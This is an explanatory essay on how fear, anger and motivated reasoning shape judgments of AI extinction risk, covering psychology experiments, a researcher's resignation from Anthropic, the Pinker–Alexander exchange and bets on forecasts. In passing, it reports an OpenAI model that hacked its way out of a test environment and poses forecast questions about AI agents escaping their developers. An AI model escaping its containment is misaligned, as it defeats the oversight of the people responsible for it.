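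*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* reports that fear raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. The same pattern appeared in people who were already afraid or angry before the experiment. Men gave less pessimistic estimates than women, and differences in emotion explained 60% to 80% of that gap.

This experiment is closer to the AI case than a question about gum disease is, because the emotions were about the danger itself. But the frightening and infuriating clips showed different things, so they may have reminded people of different evidence. This can't fully explain the results, because the emotions also affected estimates of routine risks such as catching flu, and news about terrorism is not evidence about flu. By contrast, *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez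 and colleagues, 2003) found that living within 100 miles of the World Trade Center was related to people's estimates of terrorism risk but not of routine risks, which is the pattern relevant information should produce.

Participants in this experiment made forecasts that could later be checked. According to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003), they put their own chance of being directly affected by terrorism in the next year at 20% on average, and the average American's chance at 48%. With about 285 million Americans, even the lower figure implied that some 57 million would be affected, far more than actually were.

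The two figures also contradict each other. In a representative sample, the average of people's own risks should match the average American's risk, so one can't be 20% while the other is 48%. Anyone could have seen in November 2001 that at least one of the estimates was wrong, without waiting a year to see what happened.

Anger probably made the estimates more accurate, but only because it lowered estimates that happened to be far too high. If Americans had been underestimating the risk of terrorism, as they probably were in August 2001, the same anger would have made their estimates worse.

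However, a quiet year doesn't prove the 20% figure wrong. Someone might have believed there was a one-in-five chance of a single attack that would affect every American. Even if they were right, there was a four-in-five chance that nothing would happen that year. Any forecast that AI will kill everyone is likewise about a single outcome that would affect everyone.

Anger may also lead people to expect too much of a remedy. Baruch Fischhoff, one of the researchers, warned in Medical News Today (2005) that people who let themselves get angry may exaggerate an anti-terrorism programme's chance of success. An angry advocate could likewise be too confident that a particular AI law would prevent a catastrophe.

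### Which predictions held up

The 2001 studies had almost 5,000 citations by 2022, but nobody had published a direct replication. Lu, Efendić and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the first three studies online with 780 Americans. Their paper is a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected any data.

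The table shows how answers changed with each extra point on the researchers' measures of anger and fear, among people who were otherwise equally emotional. Optimism means expecting more good events, or fewer bad ones, than similar people will experience. People answered on a scale from −4 to 4 for optimism and from 1 to 6 for gambling.

| | Anger | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism about all events | +0.22 | −0.21 |
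| Optimism about good events | +0.68 | −0.19 |
| Optimism about bad events | −0.20 | −0.22 |
| Optimism about ambiguous events | +0.51 | −0.36 |
| Willingness to gamble with lives | +0.42 | No clear link |

As the framework predicts, fearful people were more pessimistic, while angry people were more optimistic overall and more willing to gamble. But fearful people were no less willing to gamble than others, and angry people were also pessimistic when the events were bad.

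Angry people in this study were optimistic because they expected more good events than other people did, such as awards and new jobs, not because they expected fewer accidents or illnesses. An AI catastrophe is a bad event, so this result doesn't show that anger lowers estimates of extinction risk.

The prediction about ambiguous events technically held, but this may have been because most of those events were good. When Lu and colleagues sorted the events by how predictable and controllable participants thought they were, six of the seven ambiguous ones were good, including doubling one's income and marrying someone wealthy. The researchers also tested hope, a pleasant emotion that involves uncertainty. The framework predicts that hopeful people, like fearful people, will be pessimistic about ambiguous events, but hopeful participants were optimistic.

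Chambers (2024), the editor who oversaw the review, titled his recommendation *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, which seems fair, as does one reviewer's description of the replication as "partially successful".

The figures for anger in the table also compare people who are equally fearful, but anger and fear tend to go together. Without that adjustment for fear, angrier people were slightly more pessimistic overall. So if Martin knows only that an advocate is prone to anger, he should expect the advocate's risk estimates to be a little higher than average, not lower.

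Lu and colleagues didn't repeat the fourth study, so they only measured how prone people were to fear and anger and didn't induce either emotion. Their results therefore can't show that the emotions caused the estimates. Angry people may have been pessimistic about bad events because more bad things happen to them. Lerner and Keltner cite evidence that people prone to anger lead riskier lives. If so, an angry man who expects a divorce or a car crash may be judging his own risk accurately.

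The main question, in which participants compared their own chances with those of similar people, is also poorly suited to AI risk. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill both Ruth and her neighbour, so she should rate her own chances as average whether she puts the risk at 0.1% or 20%.

### How strong the effect of fear is

*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 68 groups totalling 9,544 people. Some of the studies measured how likely or how bad people thought various outcomes were, and others measured whether people took risks. Fear was associated with higher estimates of risk and less risk-taking, with an average correlation of 0.22.

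If the correlation of 0.22 also applies to estimates of AI risk, fear explains about 5% of the variation between people. Given two people picked at random, the more frightened one would give the higher estimate about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if fear and estimates were unrelated. A sceptic who attributes an advocate's 20% estimate to fear is assuming a much stronger link.

The results also varied widely between studies, and Wake and colleagues could explain only part of the variation. The average was 0.33 in studies of people with anxiety disorders, 0.16 in studies of natural differences among other people, and 0.15 in experiments that made people afraid. It was also higher when people could win or lose something real, usually money.

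On average, frightened people differed less from angry people (0.13) than from people in a neutral state (0.25). This does not fit the appraisal-tendency framework well, because if fear makes people cautious and anger makes them bold, the difference from angry people should be larger. Only 15 results compared fear with anger, so the pattern could be due to chance.

Other researchers have found less. *Trait Anxiety and Domain-Specific Risk Taking* (Hurd, Price and De Jesus, 2024) combined studies that asked people about risks in everyday life, and found a correlation of only −0.04 between anxiety and risk-taking. Bartholomeyczik and colleagues (2022) concluded from a meta-analysis of experiments on emotions unrelated to the decision that anger makes people more willing to take risks, but they found no evidence that fear has any effect. In the last of three studies in *Fear From Afar, Not So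 Risky After All* (Mayiwar and Björklund, 2021), people thought about something in their lives that was currently frightening them or making them angry. This made no overall difference to the risks they took or perceived.

The source of the uncertainty may also matter. Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez (2012), in *Emotion, Decision, and Risk*, compared bets on a random device with bets on what another person would do. Frightened people were more cautious than angry people when betting on the device, but less cautious when betting on the other person. Someone who is angry expects others to behave badly, which is a reason not to bet on them. The risk from AI depends heavily on what companies and governments do, so it may be more like a bet on another person than a bet on a random device.

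Anger may also affect men and women differently. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) describes an experiment in which people chose between a guaranteed sum of money and a gamble worth the same on average. Anger made men more likely to gamble but had no such effect on women.

### Inferring danger from anxiety

None of these experiments shows whether people treat their fear as evidence of danger. A frightened person might give a higher estimate because she remembers more disasters, or because she pays more attention to bad news. Arntz, Rauner and van den Hout looked for the inference directly in their 1995 study, *If I feel anxious, there must be danger*.

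Researchers asked patients with anxiety disorders, and people without them, to imagine themselves in a series of short scenes and rate how dangerous each one was. They separately varied whether the facts of the scene showed danger or safety and whether the person in it felt anxious. For example, two versions of a scene might both describe a lift that stops briefly between floors and then starts again, but the person in it would feel a surge of panic in only one.

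People without a disorder judged the danger by the facts. The patients also used the facts, but they rated a scene as more dangerous if it included their own anxiety, in effect counting the anxiety as further evidence. Gangemi, Mancini and van den Hout (2012), in *Behavior as information*, describe a similar inference from people's own behaviour: "If I avoid, then there must be a danger". Someone who sits near the exit as a precaution may later take this as proof that the room was unsafe.

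According to *The fallacy of ex consequentia reasoning*, which extends this work to post-traumatic stress, anxiety can seem to confirm that something terrible is about to happen, and this belief then makes the person more anxious. People who reason this way have trouble recognising a false alarm because they take their anxiety as evidence that the danger was real.

This is the best evidence that some people give fear too much weight. It is also a reason not to distrust frightened people in general, since those without a disorder didn't make the mistake. Ruth's dread doesn't show that she reasons as the patients did. To check, she could imagine that her dread disappeared overnight and nothing else changed. If she would then lower her estimate, she has been using the dread as evidence.

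In the lift, a few facts settle whether there is any danger, but nobody can list comparable facts for advanced AI. That leaves more room for a feeling to reflect something the known facts omit. It also leaves more room for the mistake, because no fact about AI could show Ruth conclusively that her alarm was false.

### A shift is not always an error

Suppose calm people put the chance of some disaster at 3%, and fear raises their estimate to 5%. Fear has made them more accurate if the true chance is 6%, and less accurate if it is 1%. An experimenter who knows only that fear added two percentage points can't tell which, so calling the change a bias assumes that the calm estimate was right.

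Some experiments asked for estimates that could be checked against official statistics, such as the number of Americans who die of strokes. Lerner and Keltner could have tested whether fearful or angry students came closer, but their theory was only about who would give higher estimates. Choices between gambles usually have no correct answer. Someone who prefers a certain $10 to a 50% chance of $20 knows the odds and would rather have the $10. If fear makes that choice more common, it has changed people's preferences rather than their beliefs. Similarly, Ruth might support a much stricter AI law than Martin because she is afraid, even though they both put the risk at 10%.

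Many of the experiments also used incidental emotions, which have nothing to do with what people are judging. Mayiwar and Björklund call the influence of such emotions "often unwanted", and quote a review in which Lerner and others consider integral emotions, which arise from the decision itself, a defensible basis for making it. An experiment in which thinking about a stressful job makes people overestimate their risk of a car crash is a good reason not to estimate AI risk after a bad day at work, but it is much weaker evidence about fear that comes from reading about AI. The meta-analysis by Wake and colleagues doesn't provide this evidence either, because it excluded studies that only asked whether people feared a particular thing, such as terrorism or cancer.

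### An experiment on AI forecasts

In a better experiment, participants would make forecasts about AI that could be checked within a year. One question might be whether any company will report by June that an AI agent has escaped from a test environment. Other questions should be about good events, such as regulators approving a drug that an AI system designed, since anger seems to affect estimates of good and bad events differently.

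Everyone would read the same factual briefing and write down a first set of forecasts. Then the researchers would assign people at random to write for ten minutes about one of five subjects:

- what frightens them about AI
- what angers them about AI companies
- a frightening experience that had nothing to do with AI
- an infuriating experience that had nothing to do with AI
- their journey to work

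Finally, everyone would forecast again. Nobody would receive new information between forecasts, so a difference between the groups would come from what they had written about and how it made them feel. The researchers would need about 170 people in each group, or 850 in total, to have a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the average in earlier experiments on fear. They should recruit both advocates and sceptics, and both people who work on AI and people who don't.

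The researchers could then score each forecast by squaring its distance from what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose there are 50 questions about bad events and 10 of those events happen. These are the average scores for four possible forecasters:

| | Forecast for the 10 events that happen | Forecast for the 40 that don't | Average score |
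|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10% | 10% | 0.17 |
| Fear raises every forecast slightly | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Fear raises every forecast a lot | 40% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Fear raises only the right forecasts | 40% | 10% | 0.08 |

The second forecaster does slightly better than the calm one, but only because the calm forecasts were too low. Anger probably improved estimates of terrorism for a similar reason, since those estimates were too high. The last forecaster's fear is much more valuable because it distinguishes dangerous situations from safe ones. If frightened people in the experiment made forecasts like the last forecaster's, their fear would reflect something that calm people had missed. If their forecasts were like the third forecaster's, sceptics would have good evidence that fear distorts forecasts about AI.

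Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2005) questioned their sample again about a year after the attacks for *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* and found that people's estimates had changed. Fischhoff advised anyone judging past decisions to consult records rather than memory. An advocate or a sceptic who says "I always thought it was about 5%" may sincerely misremember, so people would have to record all their forecasts at the time to know later what they had thought.

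The researchers should also ask for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2040 and by 2100. They couldn't score the answers for accuracy, but they could check whether they were consistent. Anyone who gives a higher chance for 2040 than for 2100 has made a mistake, and it would be useful to know whether frightened or angry people make it more often.

Researchers could also compare the people who wrote about AI with those who wrote about something else. Suppose a person's estimate of extinction risk rises from 5% to 8% after ten minutes of writing about a neighbour's vicious dog. The true risk might be 8%, but the dog is no evidence of that, so the person should return to 5%. If writing about AI also raises estimates by three points, the increase probably comes from fear itself rather than from anything people remembered about AI. A larger increase after writing about AI would be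 harder to interpret, because people might have recalled good reasons for concern or only vivid scenes from films. Researchers would have to read what the participants wrote to find out which.

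## Motivated reasoning among those who warn and those who reassure

If Martin argued that AI was harmless, Ruth could say that he had just raised his pension contributions and wanted the world to last until he retired. He could reply that she had warned all her friends and would look foolish if nothing happened. Each would be accusing the other of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants as well as by the evidence. The fearful students who gave higher estimates of deaths from floods had nothing to gain from a higher number, but many people who argue about AI care which answer turns out to be right.

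### How people reach the conclusions they want

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people can believe what they want only if they find a justification that seems reasonable. As they look for one, their wishes affect what they remember and which evidence they question. Because this search feels like weighing the evidence, they sincerely think they have been objective.

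In one of her experiments, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Consumption made no such difference among men, who had nothing to fear from the article, or among women when the article described the danger as mild. So the heavy consumers doubted the evidence when it was bad news for them, and weren't just defending coffee.

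The legal scholar Dan Kahan thinks people often reason to protect their place in a group. One voter's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but she could lose some friends if she disagrees with them. So it is in her interest to agree with them whether or not they are right.

Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* by showing 1,111 Americans the results of an invented study. Some of them read that it was about a skin cream:

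| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Rashes got better in only 75% of the people who used the cream (223 of 298), compared with 84% of those who didn't (107 of 128), but it is easy to notice that 223 is the largest number and conclude that the cream works. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as counts of cities where crime had fallen or risen, grouped by whether the cities had banned carrying concealed handguns. For some participants in each group, the researchers swapped the column headings so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion.

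People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream question, whatever their politics. On the gun question, those in this group whose side the data supported were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than those whose side it contradicted. Among people who were worse with numbers, the gap was 25 points. Perhaps the numerate participants did the harder calculation only when they disliked the easy answer.

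Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample. So being good with numbers may not make the bias worse, but there is little reason to think it protects anyone, including AI researchers.

Kahan and other colleagues also found that people were more likely to count a scientist with excellent credentials as an expert if his conclusion suited their values. This matters for AI because much of the dispute is about whom to trust. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on AI. Hinton and Bengio warn of catastrophe, but Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. Someone who cites the award as a reason to trust Hinton but not LeCun is probably choosing experts by their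 conclusions.

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes "a nascent, identity-based conflict" between people most concerned about AI's existing effects on society and people most concerned about future dangers. Party politics could add to this conflict. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, while President Trump, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026), largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering. If opinions about extinction become a way to show party loyalty, voters will have a reason to hold them that has nothing to do with AI.

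### Why fear can lead to denial or exaggeration

The caffeine experiment suggests that people who feel threatened may deny the danger. Research on health campaigns suggests that this is most likely when they feel helpless. In a 2000 review, Kim Witte and Mike Allen concluded that frightening messages changed people's behaviour most when they also convinced people that they could do something effective. Without that belief, strong fear appeals mostly made people defensive. For example, a smoker who thinks he can't quit can feel better by deciding that the studies are flawed.

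Most people can do very little about advanced AI, so they may be especially tempted to deny that it is dangerous. The temptation is weaker for someone who drafts AI laws, because she has another way to deal with her fear.

Fear can also give people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose Clara, who puts the chance of extinction at 20%, has persuaded her sister not to have children. If she comes across a good argument for 2%, accepting it would mean she had frightened her sister for very little. She may also want other people to act, and notice that they listen more when she gives a higher number. After a year of saying 30% to get their attention, she may come to believe it.

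Despair can be comforting too, because someone who is certain that everyone will die by 2035 doesn't have to write to her representative or finish her degree. So even if Martin knew that fear had influenced an advocate's estimate, he couldn't tell whether the fear had raised or lowered it.

### The warnings from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He said he was leaving the industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing to build AI that could improve itself.

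*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his central claim that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity this decade. He added that this was not a marketing stunt and that, if anything, executives and senior researchers chose their words in the press to sound sensible and expressed more fear in private.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. The figure of more than 10% "within the next decade" came from Hubinger, who thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Huamani (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *'Gambling with our lives'* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

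Some coverage made Coxon sound like a more experienced witness than he was. *Fortune*'s headline on the same report said he had quit over what he saw in three years at the lab, but he had split those years between two companies. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He also said he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he feared the pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners.

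Coxon described something like motivated reasoning inside the companies. He told Mills there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing ahead. Fear of a rival suits people who want to continue, and it leads to the same decision as confidence that AI is safe.

### The charge that doom sells

Critics soon replied that warnings of extinction are good for business. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that investors who pay a fortune for AI companies need to believe the technology is extraordinarily powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. If AI can do that, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Other critics suspect the companies want rules so strict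 that only they could afford to follow them.

Serazio thinks the warnings serve as a sales pitch, "intentional or not", but he grants that the risks can be real and does not accuse Coxon of lying. Philip Ball takes a similar view in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). He believes that Coxon was truly worried and that Hubinger was acting in good faith, but thinks such alarm might still become a kind of salesmanship. Neither writer's point about sales is a reason to think the warnings are false, because a company can profit from a warning that is true.

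Alexander has good evidence against the stronger accusation that AI companies invented the danger to make money. In 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing whether superintelligent AI might destroy humanity. He didn't work in technology at the time. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half put the chance of extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or higher.

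The researchers surveyed may have been biased. Academics can see their work as more important if they believe their field might decide the fate of humanity, and researchers who were worried may have been more willing to answer. But it is hard to attribute their answers to a financial interest in Anthropic.

Another explanation, consistent with Amodei's early worries, is that everyone is sincere. People who expected AI to become immensely powerful were more likely than others to start or join AI companies. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* argues that those who warned about superintelligence inspired the founding of OpenAI and other labs by spreading the belief that it was achievable. If so, the companies didn't have to tell employees what to think, because they attracted people who already believed in AI's power. Those who stopped believing may have left. This could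 also explain why Marks found senior staff more worried, though they may simply know more.

It is also unclear whether warnings of doom help AI companies commercially. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency. The commercials he describes promote AI for tasks such as organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. He also calls AI "deeply unpopular". Sanders used Coxon's warning to argue for a pause in development and a ban on superintelligence, which a company about to sell shares would hardly want. A warning can impress investors and alarm legislators at the same time, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

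### Incentives on each side

Both those who warn and those who reassure can gain from being believed. These are some of the things that might tempt them:

| | Those who warn | Those who reassure |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Safety jobs, donations and book sales depend on the danger, and talk of AI's power may attract investors | Salaries, shares and sales depend on nobody stopping the work |
| Status | Being the one who saw it coming | Being the one who didn't fall for the panic |
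| Belonging | Friends who are also afraid | Friends who find the fear ridiculous |
| Significance | Helping to save humanity at the most important moment in its history | Building a technology that cures diseases, or defending reason against hysteria |
| Comfort | An explanation for dread they already feel | A future for their children, and no need to change anything |

Ball thinks feeling significant matters a great deal in Silicon Valley. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* says that technology companies have cultivated a myth of "super-smart men" whose creations the rest of us can't understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. It is flattering to think that one's work is so brilliant that it is dangerous, but it would be just as flattering to think that it would end all disease.

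The same person can have motives both to overstate the risk and to understate it. Hubinger's job exists because people think advanced AI could be dangerous, so he would have less to do if the risk were negligible. But if he put the risk at 90%, he would find it hard to explain why he works for a company that builds AI. A cynic could say that a little over 10% is the ideal number for someone in his position, but could also explain 1% by his salary and 50% by a wish for attention. Because a cynic could find a selfish motive for any estimate, finding one is not evidence that the estimate is wrong.

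### What quitting proves

Coxon gave up Anthropic shares as well as a salary. He told Mills that he left two months before any of the shares would have vested, and Alexander thinks they were probably worth millions of dollars. If Coxon had cared mainly about money, he could have waited until November to resign. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but publicly accusing a company of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to make its shares more valuable.

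People call this kind of act a costly signal because a liar would be unlikely to do it. Suppose Owen, who puts the chance of extinction at 2%, thinks 60% of researchers who warn about extinction are sincere. Suppose also that 1 in 20 sincere researchers would give up their shares to deliver the warning, compared with 1 in 200 insincere ones. The likelihood ratio is then 10, so the odds that Coxon is sincere rise from 3:2 to 30:2, a probability of about 94%.

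Owen can learn much less about extinction from Coxon's sincerity. Even if AI were harmless, many researchers would still be afraid, because they would have seen the same rapid progress and listened to the same worried colleagues. Suppose 60% of researchers like Coxon would be sincerely afraid if a catastrophe were coming, and 40% if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so even certainty that Coxon was sincere should raise Owen's estimate only from 2% to about 3%. These figures are invented, but the ratio will be small whenever sincere people are often mistaken.

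People make sacrifices for false beliefs as well as true ones. In October 1844, some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they expected Christ to return that month. In 1984, the doctor Barry Marshall drank a culture of bacteria to show that they could cause stomach disease. He became ill, and later won a Nobel Prize. Marshall was right and Miller's followers were wrong, and the difference was in the evidence they had beforehand.

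Coxon's sacrifice also doesn't rule out every selfish motive. He lost money but gained an enormous audience, and The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the speaker of the City Council invited him to testify. He may not have wanted this attention, and he could not have been sure of getting it. But attention affects which resignations the public hears about. If another researcher decided that the danger was exaggerated and left for other work, her post would probably not reach 100 million people. Former employees who aren't alarmed also have less reason to speak publicly, so counting the alarmed ones can give a skewed picture.

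Coxon is a better witness on some points than on others, but he was well placed to know what his colleagues said in private. VandeHei and Allen support him on this. They talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly "spooked". Anyone who thinks insiders are only pretending to be afraid should take this seriously.

Coxon had much less special knowledge of whether AI will kill everyone. According to Ball, when CNN asked how it might happen, Coxon pointed to the recent case in which an OpenAI model hacked its way out of a test. Ball objects that anyone who read the news could have said this. He adds that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell blamed poor security for the escape, since engineers had turned off some safeguards and left the model a route to the internet. Whatever the escape shows, Owen can read about it himself, so he shouldn't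 count Coxon's fear of it as further evidence.

Insiders may also have seen unreleased models. VandeHei and Allen think it would therefore be reckless to ignore these insiders, but also call their warnings vague and impossible to validate. Both points are reasonable. An insider's fear would be more useful if they could say which test result caused it, even without publishing the details.

### When a bad motive matters

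Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. C. S. Lewis illustrated this in the 1940s with a man who has done his accounts and thinks he has a lot of money in the bank. If you suspect wishful thinking, you have to check his sums rather than study his psychology. His wishes matter only if the sums are wrong, in which case it may be interesting to ask why he made the mistake.

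Showing that an advocate wants attention, or that a sceptic owns shares in a chip company, does not answer the argument either of them makes. Anyone can examine the reasons in an argument, and they are equally good whoever offers them.

Testimony is different because people have to take someone's word for it. Suppose a woman is buying a house and can't get into the loft, so she relies on a surveyor who says that the roof is sound. If she learns that the seller will pay him a bonus if the sale goes through, she should trust him less. If he would have called the roof sound in any condition, his report is no evidence of its condition. She should then go back to whatever she thought before she heard from him, rather than conclude that the roof leaks.

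If a surveyor who gets a bonus when a house sells tells the buyer that the roof leaks, she should trust him more than usual, because saying so loses him the bonus. An AI executive who warns of extinction is in a similar position if such warnings hurt AI companies. If they help, he is more like a surveyor who recommends the house. As long as nobody knows which is true, his position at the company is a poor reason either to believe him or to dismiss him.

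Hubinger's 10% estimate rests almost entirely on his word. Ball complains that nobody seems curious about how Hubinger arrived at it, and says that it "seems plucked out of thin air". Readers who can't see the reasoning can reasonably consider Hubinger's job, shares and colleagues when deciding how much weight to give the number. They should treat LeCun's reassurance the same way. But if either man publishes his reasons, readers should focus on those instead.

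### The letters between Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander argued publicly about AI through the autumn. Their exchange contains attacks on motives, but also a way to argue without them. On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate. He complained that Pinker had said, or promoted others who said, that advocates fear AI because they are male, or that they can't be trusted because of their "unconventional lifestyles".

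In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined to debate, saying that debates reward clever put-downs and that the audience may be biased from the start. He said he had never called Alexander names and admired him immensely. He still thought most stories of AI doom were preposterous, but wrote that attacking an idea "should not be confused with attacking a person".

Pinker had not always separated criticism of an argument from remarks about the people who make it. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quoted his complaint that people who worry about AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements. Their membership has no bearing on whether they are right. The habit he meant was building a long chain of reasoning from one dubious assumption after another, which is a fair thing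 to object to. If an argument needs five independent assumptions, each 80% likely, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. A defender of the argument can answer by showing that it needs fewer assumptions, or that they are more likely than Pinker thinks.

Alexander's reply on 6 October was ruder. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and admitted that he would enjoy watching Pinker squirm on a stage. But he agreed that debates are a bad way to find the truth, and he addressed Pinker's arguments before questioning his honour.

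Pinker first argued that advocates treat intelligence as a power that can keep growing until it becomes omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of human ability. He added that AI systems that are better at one mental task tend to be better at others, much like people and animals.

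Alexander has the stronger argument about whether AI will keep improving. He also quotes Pinker doubting in 2023 that AI would "improve exponentially". At the time, chatbots couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. Models have since solved famous problems in mathematics. But Pinker's point about experiments still holds. A mathematician needs only to think, whereas someone who wants to make a new drug has to test it, and a very intelligent AI may have to wait for the results too. Neither point settles whether powerful AI systems would want to harm people.

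In November Pinker in turn held Alexander to account for *AI 2027*, which named 2027 as the single most likely year. Pinker observed that 2027 was about six weeks away, but conceded that the forecasters' median dates were somewhat later. Most people in the scenario die in mid-2030, so if the world is intact at the end of 2027, that won't refute the prediction of extinction. But the scenario also describes how quickly AI will progress before then, and people can already compare that with what has happened.

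Each man's past record is useful because it doesn't depend on guesses about his motives, and it may reveal motivated reasoning better than those guesses do. According to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, in a 2022 group discussion of GPT-3, Pinker was more impressed by the program's blunders and Alexander by its abilities. Either man might have been noticing what he wanted to see. Later models made fewer of those blunders, which supports Alexander's judgment on that question, whatever his reasons for it.

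Pinker also objects to the numbers. Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three, and Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire, quotes Pinker as calling such figures "moods with decimal points". The phrase is a guess about where the figures come from, but Alexander's other forecasts could help test it. If he has given a 25% chance to many other events and about a quarter of them have happened, he can turn his judgment into useful numbers, at least for events of that kind. If nearly all or none of them have happened, Pinker's objection has merit. Either result might not apply to extinction, which may be a different kind of event.

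The two men agree that bets can help people find the truth, and Pinker wants the bets to be about verifiable predictions. Someone who bets that everyone will die can't collect after winning, but the sceptic can pay in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030.

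Suppose Owen and Clara make a similar bet for 2050. Owen thinks the chance of extinction by then is 2%, and Clara thinks it is 20%. He gives her $100 now. Ignoring interest, she should be willing to promise any repayment up to $125, because she thinks there is only an 80% chance she will have to make it. He should accept anything above about $102. They could settle on $115 without discussing each other's motives, and both would have a small reason to get the estimate right.

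The result would not teach them much, though. Owen gives humanity a 98% chance of surviving to 2050 and Clara gives it 80%, so survival would favour his estimate only slightly. They would learn more from a series of bets on what should happen first if Clara is right, such as whether an AI agent will escape from its developers and stay free for a month.

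## How to weigh an emotional argument about AI

Owen and Clara can settle some of their differences with bets, but most people who hear a warning about AI have to judge it long before a bet could be settled. Often the speaker wants to frighten them. Hardly anyone would accuse a doctor of bad reasoning for telling a patient that his blood pressure could kill him unless he takes his tablets, even though she is appealing to fear, which logic textbooks traditionally treat as a fallacy.

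### When an appeal to fear is a fallacy

The philosopher Douglas Walton tried to separate good appeals to fear from bad ones in *Scare Tactics* (2000). According to a review by Snoeck Henkemans (2001), Walton thought such an appeal had three parts. The speaker describes an outcome that frightens the audience, recommends an action, and argues that the audience should take it to avoid the outcome. For example, a doctor might warn a patient about a stroke, recommend tablets, and argue that the patient should take them because they make a stroke less likely.

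Walton also set out the reasoning as a list of premises, which Innocenti (2007) quotes in *Evaluating Fear Appeals*. A version about AI might go like this:

1. If companies keep making AI more powerful at the present pace, people will lose control of it.
2. Losing control of AI would be very bad for you.
3. It would be bad enough to frighten you.

Therefore, you should support a slowdown.

The third premise is about the audience, and the first two support the conclusion just as well without it. If the first two are true, Martin has a reason to support a slowdown even though he feels nothing. Fear may get him to act on that reason, but it can't make up for a weak first premise, and most of the dispute about AI is over that premise.

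The conclusion of an emotional argument also has to be about what to do. Some of the writers Walton discusses think it is a fallacy to appeal to bad consequences to support a factual claim. Nobody argues that AI will kill everyone because that would be terrible, but a father who can't bear to think that his children have no future, and so concludes that the sceptics must be right, makes this mistake.

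Walton distinguished weak arguments from fallacious ones. An appeal to fear is weak if the speaker can't answer obvious questions, such as whether there is another way to avoid the outcome or whether the remedy has bad side effects. It is fallacious only if the error is so serious, or the tactic so deceptive, that it stops the conversation from achieving its purpose. For example, Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Jacob Coxon had not told people what to do about his warning. If so, the warning gave people little guidance, but it could still be true.

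Walton held that the same words can be acceptable in one kind of conversation and out of place in another. He allowed threats in a negotiation, for example, but not in a discussion meant to test which view is right. He accepted that a political debate can mix several kinds of conversation. At a single hearing on AI, politicians may want to learn how large the risk is, bargain over a bill and impress voters. Innocenti objects that it can be hard to say which kind of conversation a real argument belongs to, and that it seems unfair to hold speakers to the rules of a kind they don't recognise.

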